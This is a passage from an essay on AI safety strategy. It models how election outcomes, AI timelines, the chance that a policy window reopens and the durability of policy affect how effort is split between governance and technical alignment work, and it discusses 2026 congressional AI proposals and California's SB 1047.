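Very short timelines change the answer because they change which government will be in office when policy matters. Someone in 2023 who expected dangerous AI before January 2025 should have ignored the election. For that person v was at least 1, and probably higher, since newly recruited alignment researchers would barely have finished training. Someone who expected it between 2025 and 2028 should have cared only about which policies the next president would leave in place, which is the case the formula describes. MIRI's researchers had a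 median estimate of nine years in the autumn of 2023, long enough to span two presidential elections. On that timeline, one hostile term was a setback but need not have been decisive.

The formula also assumes that a window never reopens. Let r be the chance that it reopens in time, and s the fraction of governance work's value that would then be available. The value after a hostile turn becomes (1 − r) × d + r × s instead of d. With r = 0.5, s = 0.8 and the other numbers as before, v rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and the best governance share rises from 37.5 to 43 per cent.

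In 2024, people could foresee some chance of a reopening, because the president's party had lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterm elections from 1946 to 2022. Few if any foresaw the size of the 2026 landslide, and how much the new Congress can do is still unclear. Hashim expected it to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thought a chastened Trump might sign it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) is more cautious. It predicts hearings and document requests early in the year, but warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, partly because Democrats disagree among themselves.

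The caution seems better founded, because Trump can still veto a bill. But the proposals are evidence that earlier work keeps some value. Maria Cantwell, who defended state laws in 2025 by talking about robocalls, is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the National Law Review, she now wants enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Anyone who worked on the governance plans of 2023 would recognize these ideas, and NIST already has a group that tests AI models.

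### Durability was partly a choice

Planners could influence d by choosing which governance work to do, though the analysis so far has treated it as a fact they had to guess. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.6, with p still at 0.5, lifts v from 0.6 to 0.8, so the same governance staff produce a third more expected value. The field could have gained more from this increase than from moving 138 people into technical research.

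Everyone involved knew that no statute stood behind Biden's order, the US institute or the company commitments. So a careful person in late 2023 would still have worked on governance, but would have put less of that effort into things that one signature could end.

One excuse is that Republicans controlled the House, which made a federal law on catastrophic risk very unlikely. Another is that the field did not rely on Washington alone. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, nine months before the election, with the Center for AI Safety's political arm among its sponsors. The bill was a good hedge if the sponsors were thinking about a change of president, but they may simply have found a state senator willing to carry it.
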